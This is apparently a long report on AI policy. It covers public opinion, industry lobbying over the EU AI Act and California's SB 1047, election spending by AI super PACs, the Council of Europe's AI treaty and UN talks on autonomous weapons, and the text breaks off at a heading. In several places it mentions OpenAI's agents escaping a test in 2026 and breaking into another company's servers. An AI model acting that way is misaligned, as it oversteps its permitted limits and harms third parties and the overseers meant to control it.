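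Respondents give up nothing by answering yes to such questions, and the wording strongly affects their answers. During the fight over California's SB 1047 in 2024, polls for a group that favoured the bill found strong support. California's Chamber of Commerce told respondents that small start-ups might face fines of tens of millions of dollars, and found more opposition than support. Few respondents had views about the bill before the pollster described it.

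Politicians care more about salience, the weight that voters give an issue when they choose a candidate. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem without offering a list, AI hardly appeared. A 64% majority has less influence on politicians if it votes on other issues than a determined 10% that votes on AI.

By November 2026, some AI issues were clearly moving votes. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping the Democrats win Congress. But people often object to data centres because of electricity bills, water and noise, so their votes are poor evidence of demand for a treaty on superintelligence. Still, a politician who wants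 such a treaty can now find a more receptive audience.

### Lobbying over the EU AI Act and SB 1047

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, contained little about general-purpose models. As lawmakers moved to cover them, OpenAI told EU officials in a 2022 document that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. *Time* obtained the document and reported in June 2023 that the draft the European Parliament had just approved was close to what OpenAI had asked for on this point. This suggests that OpenAI may have influenced the draft, but other companies wanted the same thing, and there was a decent argument that risk depends on how a model is used.

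The sharpest fight came in late 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for these models with codes of conduct. France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha had lobbied for lighter rules, and Mistral's adviser Cédric O was a former French digital minister. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials that year, 84 of them with industry. The final law contains binding duties despite the three governments' proposal, but Mistral's side won exemptions for open-source models and a high threshold for the strictest rules.

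Companies kept lobbying after the law passed. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused at first, then proposed delays that November, and the AI Omnibus of 2026 postponed most of the high-risk rules. Lobbying probably helped, but the technical standards companies needed to comply were also late, and some governments wanted more time anyway. The duties on general-purpose models went ahead on schedule.

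In California, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Campaign groups, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, sponsored the bill. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to have a way to shut these models down and barred them from releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state could have sued developers that broke these rules.

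OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the rules should be federal and that the bill would drive talent out of the state. Anthropic asked for changes. Wiener then dropped a proposed new regulator and narrowed the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had requested both changes, which is clear evidence of company influence. Its chief executive then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of the leading laboratories.

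California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He said the bill regulated models based only on their size and cost, and could give the public false confidence about smaller ones. That objection could equally justify a broader law, so it was probably not his only reason. Newsom also faced pressure from prominent Democrats in Congress and from an industry that pays a good deal of the state's taxes.

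When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he also appointed a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener put both into SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed and Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. Campaigners can fairly claim that without SB 1047 there would have been no expert group and probably no SB 53. But SB 53 left out the earlier bill's duty not to release an unreasonably dangerous model, which lobbyists can claim as their achievement. New York's RAISE Act lost a similar duty in 2025, after industry had objected to the governor for months.

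### Preemption and election spending

Rather than fight in one state after another, many companies wanted Congress to override the states. OpenAI asked the White House for this in March 2025. The first attempt in Congress ended with the Senate's 99–1 vote that July. Republicans tried again on 20 November, looking for a way to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes (LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025)). The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Newsletter November 2025* (2025) blamed AI companies for the attempt and urged readers to oppose it. Congress left preemption out of the bill, and supporters had to settle for Trump's executive order.

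The industry also tried to change who sits in Congress. Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with around $100 million and wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, a rival network, wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei personally gave it $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that the money not go to elections.

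AI groups spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats. The widely quoted figure of $250 million includes the cryptocurrency industry. The table lists some of the main contests, with figures from Stan and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Contest | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First, about $15 million for Bores | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
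| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, $4.8 million for Darline Graham, Republican (White counts nearly $4.1 million) | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, just over $1 million for Mike Rogers, Republican | Rogers lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques, Republican, in the primary | Marques lost the general election |
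| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, Republican, in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules, $612,000 against Buckhout | Buckhout lost the general election |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans, Republican | Evans lost |

Leading the Future sought to defeat Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, as a warning to other lawmakers. The two networks spent more on this primary than on any other, about two-fifths of their total primary spending by Sledge's figures. Bores lost to Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat didn't go to an opponent of regulation. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

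They then became much more cautious. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and most of Leading the Future's money had gone to safe seats. Backing candidates who were sure to win produced a high success rate and perhaps some gratitude, but it didn't change who sits in Congress. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

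Candidates backed by the industry did badly, but that doesn't mean voters punished them for the industry's money. Republicans lost across the country, and the Republican whom Public First backed in Alabama lost too. AI money could not overcome a strong national swing. How much a primary like Bores's frightens state legislators will only become clear when they decide whether to sponsor the next bill.

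### Do rules protect the companies that support them?

Companies have supported some binding rules. Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that powerful models should need a licence, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and OpenAI has called for mandatory national requirements. Critics suspect that large companies want rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often get regulation designed mainly for their own benefit. Bruce Yandle, another economist, added that sincere moral allies help industries get such regulation, citing bootleggers and Baptists, who both wanted bans on Sunday alcohol sales.

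The arithmetic behind the charge is sound. If compliance costs every developer $10 million a year, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue spends 0.05% of its revenue on compliance, while one with $50 million spends 20%. A licensing requirement would be even harder on new companies, since they would have to wait for permission before earning anything.

The charge fits the actual laws less well. SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so they would cost the small company in the example nothing. SB 1047 would also have exempted almost every start-up, and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, which suggests it was not designed to benefit the largest developers. The charge is more persuasive for companies that publish their models' weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can manage a duty to control what users do with it, but a company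 that lets people download the model would find this close to impossible. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their best models, so they would gain from such a rule.

Motives are often mixed, and a company's interest in a rule doesn't make the rule bad. More useful questions are who has to comply, who is exempt, and whether the company still supports the rule when it has to comply itself. OpenAI does poorly on the last question. It called for regulation in general in 2023, then opposed the most serious bill under consideration a year later. Its president, Greg Brockman, was still funding Leading the Future's campaign against state laws in 2026, although he gave as an individual.

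### What caused the changes of 2026?

Incidents, insider warnings and campaigns all arrived within a few months of each other.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Sobel's shutdown amendment |
| May | ControlAI reaches 125 signatories |
| July | OpenAI discloses the break-in at Hugging Face; members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces its first pause |
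| 3 September | Bernie Sanders announces a bill to ban superintelligence |
| 8 September | Sobel's bill; Coxon's resignation |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slowdown |
| 20 September | OpenAI begins its second pause |
| 3 November | Congressional elections |
| 12 November | The non-profits' lawsuit |

The campaigners' influence is easiest to see in the British bill. ControlAI was already arguing for a ban in February, and had the coalition and a related amendment in place before the July break-in, so it can take credit for the bill's existence and content. The break-in may explain why 70 lawmakers were willing to back such a strong bill. Fortune (2026) reported that in late July one London politician was already calling for urgent action and global regulation in response to it.

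The proposed American ban is harder to attribute. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to propose one. ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices by the spring, and says it works with legislators in several countries on such bans. But Sanders had opposed the big technology companies for years and had already called for a pause. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from his office, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who evade the bans and dissolution for companies that do, but the text alone doesn't show whose idea the proposal was. Campaigners probably made it easier to imagine, and may have done more.

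OpenAI's two pauses should not count as campaign victories, since both followed its own security failures. Bot Mutiny notes in its account of the Florida lawsuit that OpenAI paused after the state's attorney general asked a court in September to stop it from developing new models without outside oversight. The containment failure explains that pause better than the lawsuit does, although the pending motion may have made the decision easier.

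Campaigners for AI safety did not win the elections or the votes on data centres either. Local groups and worries about the cost of living did more to decide both. The new Congress may still give these campaigners a chance they could not have created themselves.

### Does alarm backfire or crowd out present harms?

Some researchers think talk of extinction does damage. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied to the 2023 pause letter that it focused on imaginary future minds and distracted from present harms, such as the exploitation of workers. On this view, attention is limited, and companies are happy to discuss a distant apocalypse if it spares them questions about discrimination or copyright today.

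Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants headlines about catastrophic risks. Those participants became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. The experiments measured opinions shortly after reading, so they leave open whether a legislature with time for only one AI bill a year would neglect present harms.

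Warnings about AI's dangers can also encourage its development. Investors may be drawn to a system described as powerful enough to end the world, and a government that believes AI will decide the balance of power may speed up to stay ahead of its rival. Awkwardly for campaigners, Musk signed the pause letter and also founded a competitor. Campaigners reply that companies were already promising investors extraordinary power, and that without the warnings people would have heard only those promises. This is a reasonable defence, but it is stronger for warnings paired with a specific rule than for general alarm, which leaves each government to decide how to respond.

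Another danger is that if campaigners say disaster is two years away and nothing happens, people may ignore a later, correct warning. Arguments based on documented incidents carry less of this risk. The November plaintiffs, for example, opened their complaint with the escape of OpenAI's agents before turning to the risk of extinction.

So far, child safety and loss of control over AI have proved easier to combine as causes than the critics expected. Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online, is suing alongside groups worried about loss of control. California's legislature also addressed both issues in its 2025 session, passing SB 53 and a separate law to protect children and others from harmful companion chatbots.

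## What does the first binding AI treaty require?

The first binding AI treaty that governments adopted, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, is meant to apply their existing commitments on human rights, democracy and the rule of law to AI. Campaigners for an AI treaty mostly want one that limits the most powerful systems. The convention opened for signature in September 2024 and has not yet taken effect. Its negotiators gave up precise obligations to attract more countries, above all the United States, which signed but probably won't ratify it soon.

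### Five years from committee to signature

*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study for the Global Public Policy Institute, gives the fullest account of the negotiations. It draws on documents and seven anonymous interviews. Only one interviewee came from civil society and only one from industry, so the study is more reliable on what officials wanted than on how others saw them.

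In July 2019 the Council of Europe's member governments, acting through its Committee of Ministers, made AI a priority. That September the Committee set up a preparatory committee, which in December 2020 recommended a new binding convention rather than a non-binding text or an update of older treaties. Most people who answered a public consultation agreed, although some companies and technical experts feared that rigid rules would stifle innovation. The preparatory committee outlined a treaty in December 2021, and a new Committee on Artificial Intelligence took over to negotiate it.

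The European Commission, which spoke for all EU members, then deliberately slowed the talks because the EU was still arguing over its own AI Act and didn't want a treaty that conflicted with it. EU governments gave the Commission a mandate in November 2022, and serious bargaining began the following spring. Negotiators finished the text in March 2024, and ministers adopted it that May. GPT-2 was the best-known language model when the preparatory committee started work, and GPT-4 was already 18 months old by the signing ceremony in Vilnius.

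### Depth against breadth

A treaty has depth if its duties are exact and demanding, and breadth if many states join. Negotiators usually have to trade one for the other, because each strict duty gives some government a reason to stay out. Ten states that each tighten five rules make as many changes as fifty states that each tighten one. But breadth is only worth having if the treaty requires states to change something.

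The Commission and many EU governments, including France and Germany, preferred a broad treaty. They could accept one because the AI Act would bind companies in Europe whatever the treaty required, and complying with the Act would also satisfy the treaty. The United States also wanted flexible principles, with support from Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. According to Hoxtell, the Biden administration hoped that democracies would agree on how governments should use AI, partly to set themselves apart from China. But Congress had passed no general AI law, and American negotiators didn't want to make commitments they had no domestic authority to carry out.

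Civil society groups such as Access Now and AlgorithmWatch wanted independent oversight, outright bans on some uses, and duties that began at the research stage. They had little chance to press for these because governments kept everyone else out of the group that drafted the text. Civil society and industry had 68 representatives with observer status, but they had little time to comment and couldn't consult their members because the drafts were confidential. Javadi's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* attributes their exclusion to the United States. Hoxtell finds that the United Kingdom and some EU governments also wanted confidentiality, and that the Commission gave way. Officials said that leaks had complicated the talks and that a closed group would work faster.

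The campaigners still won a few points, including an article on assessing risks to human rights and some wording on national security.

Companies had little need to lobby over the treaty. Meta, Microsoft and IBM took part, but industry attendance at the plenary meetings dropped considerably after July 2023, when a full draft came out. By then companies could see that the treaty would state principles for governments to interpret and put no direct duties on companies. Some of the same companies fought hard over the AI Act and California's SB 1047, so their lack of interest here suggests they expected the treaty to have little effect on them.

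### The fights over companies and national security

The hardest question was whether the treaty should cover private companies. The Commission wanted to cover them by default but let states opt out. The United States would accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies acting on their behalf. Other companies would be covered only if a state opted in. Javadi thinks the United States might have left the negotiations if it had lost on this question.

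Under the treaty, each party "shall address risks and impacts" from private companies' AI, but it can choose how. Hoxtell describes the result as a win for the opt-in model, though this duty makes the treaty a little stronger than that suggests. Each party must declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles and duties to companies in full or take "other appropriate measures". The Council of Europe (2024) states in the treaty's explanatory report that these measures may be administrative or voluntary, and that governments can implement the treaty partly through industry agreements that support self-regulation. A government could therefore meet its binding duty by relying on promises that companies make and police themselves, as long as this addressed the risks.

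The US and the EU swapped roles on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly because a government that used AI for repression would then find it hard to join. EU governments insisted that security was their own business and gave the Commission no mandate to discuss it. The final text doesn't require parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law and democratic institutions. Campaigners fought for that condition, which restates duties that states already have.

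The two strongest negotiators each removed the part they couldn't accept. Vladislava Stoyanova, a legal scholar at Lund University, reviewed the available negotiating documents for the Council of Europe treaty and concluded that the drafting had lowered the level of protection. Even the Council's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the text "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty, but Concerns Remain*.

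### What the articles require

Seven of the treaty's articles set out principles: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. Most of them require each party to "adopt or maintain" measures. The explanatory report confirms that "maintain" covers existing measures, so a state whose laws already meet the requirements can ratify without passing new ones.

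The articles on remedies are more specific. If an AI system could significantly affect human rights, the state must ensure that how it works and how people use it are documented, and that authorised bodies can see this information. People affected must get enough of it to contest a decision that the system made or substantially informed, and they must be able to complain to a competent authority. States should also try to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system. However, each government decides which effects are "significant", so two parties to the treaty could treat the same system differently.

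Another article requires states to have measures to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including testing before first use "where appropriate". The treaty does not ban any use of AI. Each party only has to consider whether a ban or moratorium is necessary for uses it judges incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Besides national security, the treaty has two exemptions, one of which is national defence. Defence is entirely exempt because the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes it from the organisation's work. The treaty still covers ordinary policing, as well as systems with both civilian and security uses when they are used for civilian purposes.

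The other exemption covers research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception could matter for frontier AI. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into another company's servers, a government might have argued that the test threatened people's privacy. But that argument would work only if the treaty were in force and the United States had joined it.

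Each party must also have an independent body with enough power and money to oversee compliance. Internationally, a Conference of the Parties will discuss problems, recommend interpretations and consider additions to the treaty. Its recommendations won't be binding, and the treaty gives it no power to inspect or penalise anyone. It has no fixed timetable for meeting, but parties must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. A party can leave the treaty with little more than three months' notice.

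### One system in two countries

Norway and Ukraine have made opposite choices about private companies. Neither has ratified the treaty, so the following example assumes that both have and that it is in force.

Suppose a bank in Norway assesses loan applications with software bought from another company, and the software rejects a woman because it has learned to mark people down for career breaks. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and duties to private companies in full. If it considers the effect on her rights significant, it must ensure that she can get enough information to challenge the refusal and that an authority will hear her complaint. Norway must also have measures to address the software's risks throughout its lifecycle.

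Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures". It must still address the risk of discrimination, but it could do so through existing equality law, official guidance or a voluntary code for banks. The woman might get as much help in Ukraine as in Norway, but that would depend on Ukrainian law, because the treaty wouldn't require those particular steps.

If a welfare office uses the same software to decide benefit claims, the difference disappears.

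| Who uses the software | Norway | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| A private bank | Principles, remedies and risk measures apply in full | The state must address the risks but chooses how |
| A welfare office, or a company deciding claims for it | Apply in full | Apply in full |
| A security service protecting national security | The state need not apply the treaty | The state need not apply the treaty |
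| The developer, before anyone can use it | Exempt unless testing could interfere with rights | Exempt unless testing could interfere with rights |

A party can amend its declaration at any time. The drafters expected governments to become stricter about companies as their own laws developed, but nothing in the text stops Norway from switching to the weaker option.

### Who has joined

Only the EU has ratified the treaty. The European Parliament consented in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) records the ratification on 15 May. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* still listed no other ratification in October.

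The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, since the EU is not a member. The EU's 27 countries haven't signed separately, so as things stand the three must come from the fifteen other members that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The treaty takes effect between three and four months after it has these ratifications. If the fifth arrived on 10 December 2026 and completed the requirements, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027.

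The signatures cover 47 countries, counting the EU's members. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped write the treaty, and five of them have signed: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. China, India and Russia took no part in the negotiations. A state that wasn't involved in the drafting can join only after the treaty takes effect, and only if the existing parties unanimously agree to invite it, so any one of them could keep China out. The text is therefore more restrictive than Hoxtell's description of the treaty as open to any state.

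The United States signed the treaty under President Biden on the day it opened for signature. President Trump has since rescinded the executive order on AI that had shaped the American negotiating position, and Hoxtell judges it highly unlikely that his administration will ratify. The United States is still a signatory but has made no declaration about companies. The Europeans accepted weaker duties on companies largely to bring the Americans in, but so far they have gained only an American signature. They may have gained more from Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, which shared the American position, but those countries haven't ratified either.

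### Does the treaty add anything?

Critics have a good case that the treaty adds little. The Council of Europe's own explanatory report states that no provision is intended to create new human rights or human rights obligations. The EU, the only party so far, can comply by applying its existing AI Act. Ratification might make it slightly more awkward for the EU to weaken the Act, but the Act would probably have looked the same without the treaty.

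The criticism is less convincing for the treaty's procedural requirements. Many countries have a law against discrimination, but far fewer make sure that a person turned down by an algorithm can find out enough to challenge the decision. The explanatory report refers to "specific new obligations" in the article on remedies. A country with no AI law would also have to set up or choose an oversight body and report to other governments. Judges, possibly including those at the European Court of Human Rights, could use the treaty when they apply older rights to AI.

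The Council of Europe and the Alan Turing Institute in London have developed a voluntary method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights. About 100 people from 30 countries attended a training session on it in June 2025. This help could be valuable to small governments, but states that haven't signed the treaty can use the method too, so it isn't much of a reason to ratify.

Supporters' main reply is that states can build on a modest treaty. The preamble recognises that further instruments may supplement it. These could bind the states willing to go further, whereas an amendment would need everyone's agreement. Hoxtell points to the Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime, which opened for signature in 2001 and gradually spread well beyond Europe, with Papua New Guinea joining as recently as May 2026. But the cybercrime convention gave countries something definite to gain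 by joining, because it requires its parties to make particular acts crimes, such as breaking into a computer, and to help one another's investigators. The AI treaty offers them mainly guidance and a seat at the conference.

Javadi argues that a strong, binding United Nations treaty with fewer parties would be better than a weak one that the great powers accept, because those first parties could then work to bring in the rest. This approach would suit rules that do some good even if few countries follow them, such as a right to contest an automated decision. It would work less well for limits on frontier AI, because the countries that don't join could be the ones that build the most dangerous systems.

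The Framework Convention is a poor foundation for such limits. The Council of Europe's statute rules out anything on military AI, the Council's mandate is human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and China would need every party's consent to join. The parties could add a protocol with stricter rules for companies that use AI in lending or hiring, which would fit the convention's purpose well.

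## Why has the UN not agreed a treaty on autonomous weapons?

The Council of Europe's convention leaves out national defence, so a treaty on AI weapons has to come from somewhere else. Campaigners have sought one through the United Nations since 2013, longer than for any other binding international rule on AI. They have won over nearly a hundred governments but still have no treaty. This is mainly because any one government can block a decision in the forum where they sought it, and Russia and the United States don't want binding rules. In November 2026 the states in that forum gave themselves two more years to write a text, and left open whether it would be binding.

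### A convention in which every state has a veto

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause needless suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. It is a framework convention with five protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel.

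The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. If each of the 128 parties had a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. In practice, a small state that objects alone comes under heavy pressure and usually gives way, whereas Russia can tolerate other states' annoyance. The veto is therefore most useful to powerful states, although every party formally has one.

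The consensus rule also covers procedure. The week before the November conference, two annual CCW meetings on mines and explosive remnants of war ended without adopting their agendas, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026). Russia had refused its consent unless observers, chiefly the EU, spoke only at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner". It also wanted any state to be able to cut them off. The EU had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. The United States and Britain also objected to Russia's conditions, but no majority could overrule Russia.

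A CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, so Russia could have let the others negotiate one and then declined to join. Governments that block a treaty they don't have to join presumably expect it to affect them anyway, by making a weapon disreputable or by putting pressure on their allies and suppliers.

Consensus does keep the main military powers in the talks, and it has occasionally worked. In 1995 the parties banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. But the Pentagon had dropped its opposition shortly before, and none of the big armies badly wanted the weapons.

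### From a campaign to a draft text

Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013. The coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, has more than 250 member organisations. That November, the CCW's parties agreed to discuss the subject. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes how they held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. The group agreed some non-binding principles in 2019. The CCW's parties did not tell it to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" until 2023, and they specified that it should do so "without prejudging its nature". The group's Dutch chair then wrote and revised a draft, known as the "rolling text".

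The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, has supported binding rules since 2021. Armies listen to it more readily than to most campaigners because it works with them on the laws of war and does not oppose weapons in general. In July 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026, and he and the ICRC's president repeated the appeal that October. Negotiations hadn't started when the deadline arrived, and ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes it in one passage as the deadline for starting negotiations, not for concluding a treaty.

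The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so supporters of a treaty could show their numbers there. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 to 3. Neither resolution was binding or started negotiations on a treaty. The United States, the most important military power, voted for both. But in November 2025, under President Trump, it joined Russia in voting against the next resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee. The committee still approved that resolution by 156 votes to 5.

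Support inside the CCW grew too. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, though they asked for "an instrument" without saying that it must be legally binding. A year later the number was over 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Automated Decision Research is the research arm of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, and its counts need some care. According to a Stop Killer Robots briefing (2026), 66 of those states are parties to the CCW, which is 52% of the membership.

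The expert group finished its work on 4 September 2026, adopting a report by consensus. American and Russian negotiators had first removed several safeguards, including provisions on ethics and oversight, according to a *Washington Post* investigation summarised in NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the report left out much of the group's progress, but considered it a sufficient basis for starting negotiations.

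### What the governments disagree about

The first difficulty is deciding which weapons count. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". Suppose a soldier releases a drone over a two-kilometre square and orders it to attack anything that looks like a tank during the next hour. The drone is autonomous under this definition because it picks the vehicle, even though the soldier can call it back.

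The criteria that China proposed in 2018 count a weapon as autonomous only if, among other things, nobody can stop it once it has started and it can learn to exceed what people expect of it. Few generals would want such a weapon, so China can support a ban on using one with little effect on its own forces. The definition used by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is instead so broad that it includes the automatic guns that have protected warships from missiles for decades, which hardly anyone wants to ban.

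Supporters of a treaty therefore mostly propose banning some autonomous weapons and restricting the rest. The ICRC would ban those whose effects the user can't adequately predict and those that target people. For the rest, it would limit the targets, the area and time in which the weapons operate, and the situations in which armies use them. Under these rules, the tank-hunting drone would probably be legal over an empty battlefield but not over a busy road.

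Definitions also explain why people disagree about whether these weapons exist yet. The ICRC calls them "already a reality", while NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that humans remain in control for now, though remotely. NPR also cites a UN finding that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan this year, but a treaty on autonomous weapons wouldn't apply to those strikes if people chose the targets.

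Human control is hard to define. The ICRC and many governments want to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. American policy instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves more to the commander, who might exercise that judgment when deciding to send a drone, without watching what it attacks. "Meaningful human control" is also vague, and would restrain armies only if a treaty specified what the operator must know and be able to do.

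States disagree most about whether new law is needed at all. The laws of war already require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and to take precautions. Russia argues that these rules cover autonomous weapons, and the United States prefers voluntary norms to new prohibitions, according to the legal news site Jurist. The existing rules do apply, so it is already illegal to send a drone into a town if it can't tell a tank from a bus. Some officials add that a good autonomous weapon may make fewer mistakes than a frightened soldier, so a ban could lead to more civilian deaths.

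Supporters reply that the existing rules depend on a person judging the situation when the attack happens. In the example, the drone may strike fifty minutes after the soldier last looked at the square, by which time a school bus has arrived. Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser, told NPR that the commander remains accountable because nobody can hold a machine accountable. But a court can usually convict a commander of a war crime only if the commander acted with intent or something close to it, so nobody might be guilty if the drone makes an unforeseen error. A specific rule, such as a ban on targeting people, would be much easier to apply than a general duty to take precautions. That seems the better argument, and it would hold even if existing law covered every case in principle. Hinds also objects on moral grounds to letting an algorithm decide who dies, and greater accuracy would not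 answer that objection.

### The review conference of November 2026

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in Geneva on 16 November for a five-day review conference, which they hold about every five years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that they negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. A dozen states were willing to try for one year, as the International Committee of the Red Cross wanted. By midweek, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 supporters, though according to Jurist that total includes states that are only open to negotiating.

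Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed five years of talks on voluntary guidelines, NPR reports. Israel had also indicated reluctance to accept binding rules, and India had voted against the General Assembly's 2023 resolution. China defined autonomous weapons narrowly, so it could favour a ban in principle without backing the treaty that most supporters wanted.

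*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the text changed. Løvold publishes with Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but he quotes the wording, so readers can follow how it was weakened.

| Stage | Proposed task | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 | The seven states' proposal |
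| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" | Every operative part was in dispute |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law | New rules only "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | No longer clearly a treaty |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Legal force left open |
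| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | No "negotiate", no prohibitions or restrictions |

Press accounts differ on who was responsible. Løvold reports that Russia refused the word "negotiate" and that its chief delegate said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept it. A Swiss news report, reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), names the United States among the opponents of a specific mandate. These accounts are compatible, since both governments opposed a commitment to binding rules and Russia seems to have held out longest over the final wording. Even if Russia had accepted "negotiate", the text would still not have guaranteed a treaty. The late bargaining took place behind closed doors, so outsiders are relying on what delegates chose to tell reporters.

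According to Jurist, the draft final document that delegates approved gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to write the instrument. The parties will then decide, again by consensus, whether to make it a binding protocol.

Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward", while ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The Swiss view has some basis. Since 2023 the expert group had been allowed to draft only elements of an instrument, and now it may draft the instrument itself. The United States had also proposed five years of talks on voluntary rules, but the mandate is for two years of talks that could lead to binding ones. However, the two governments that objected in 2026 can object again in 2028, and the mandate gives them no new reason to agree.

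### How campaigners got treaties on landmines and cluster munitions

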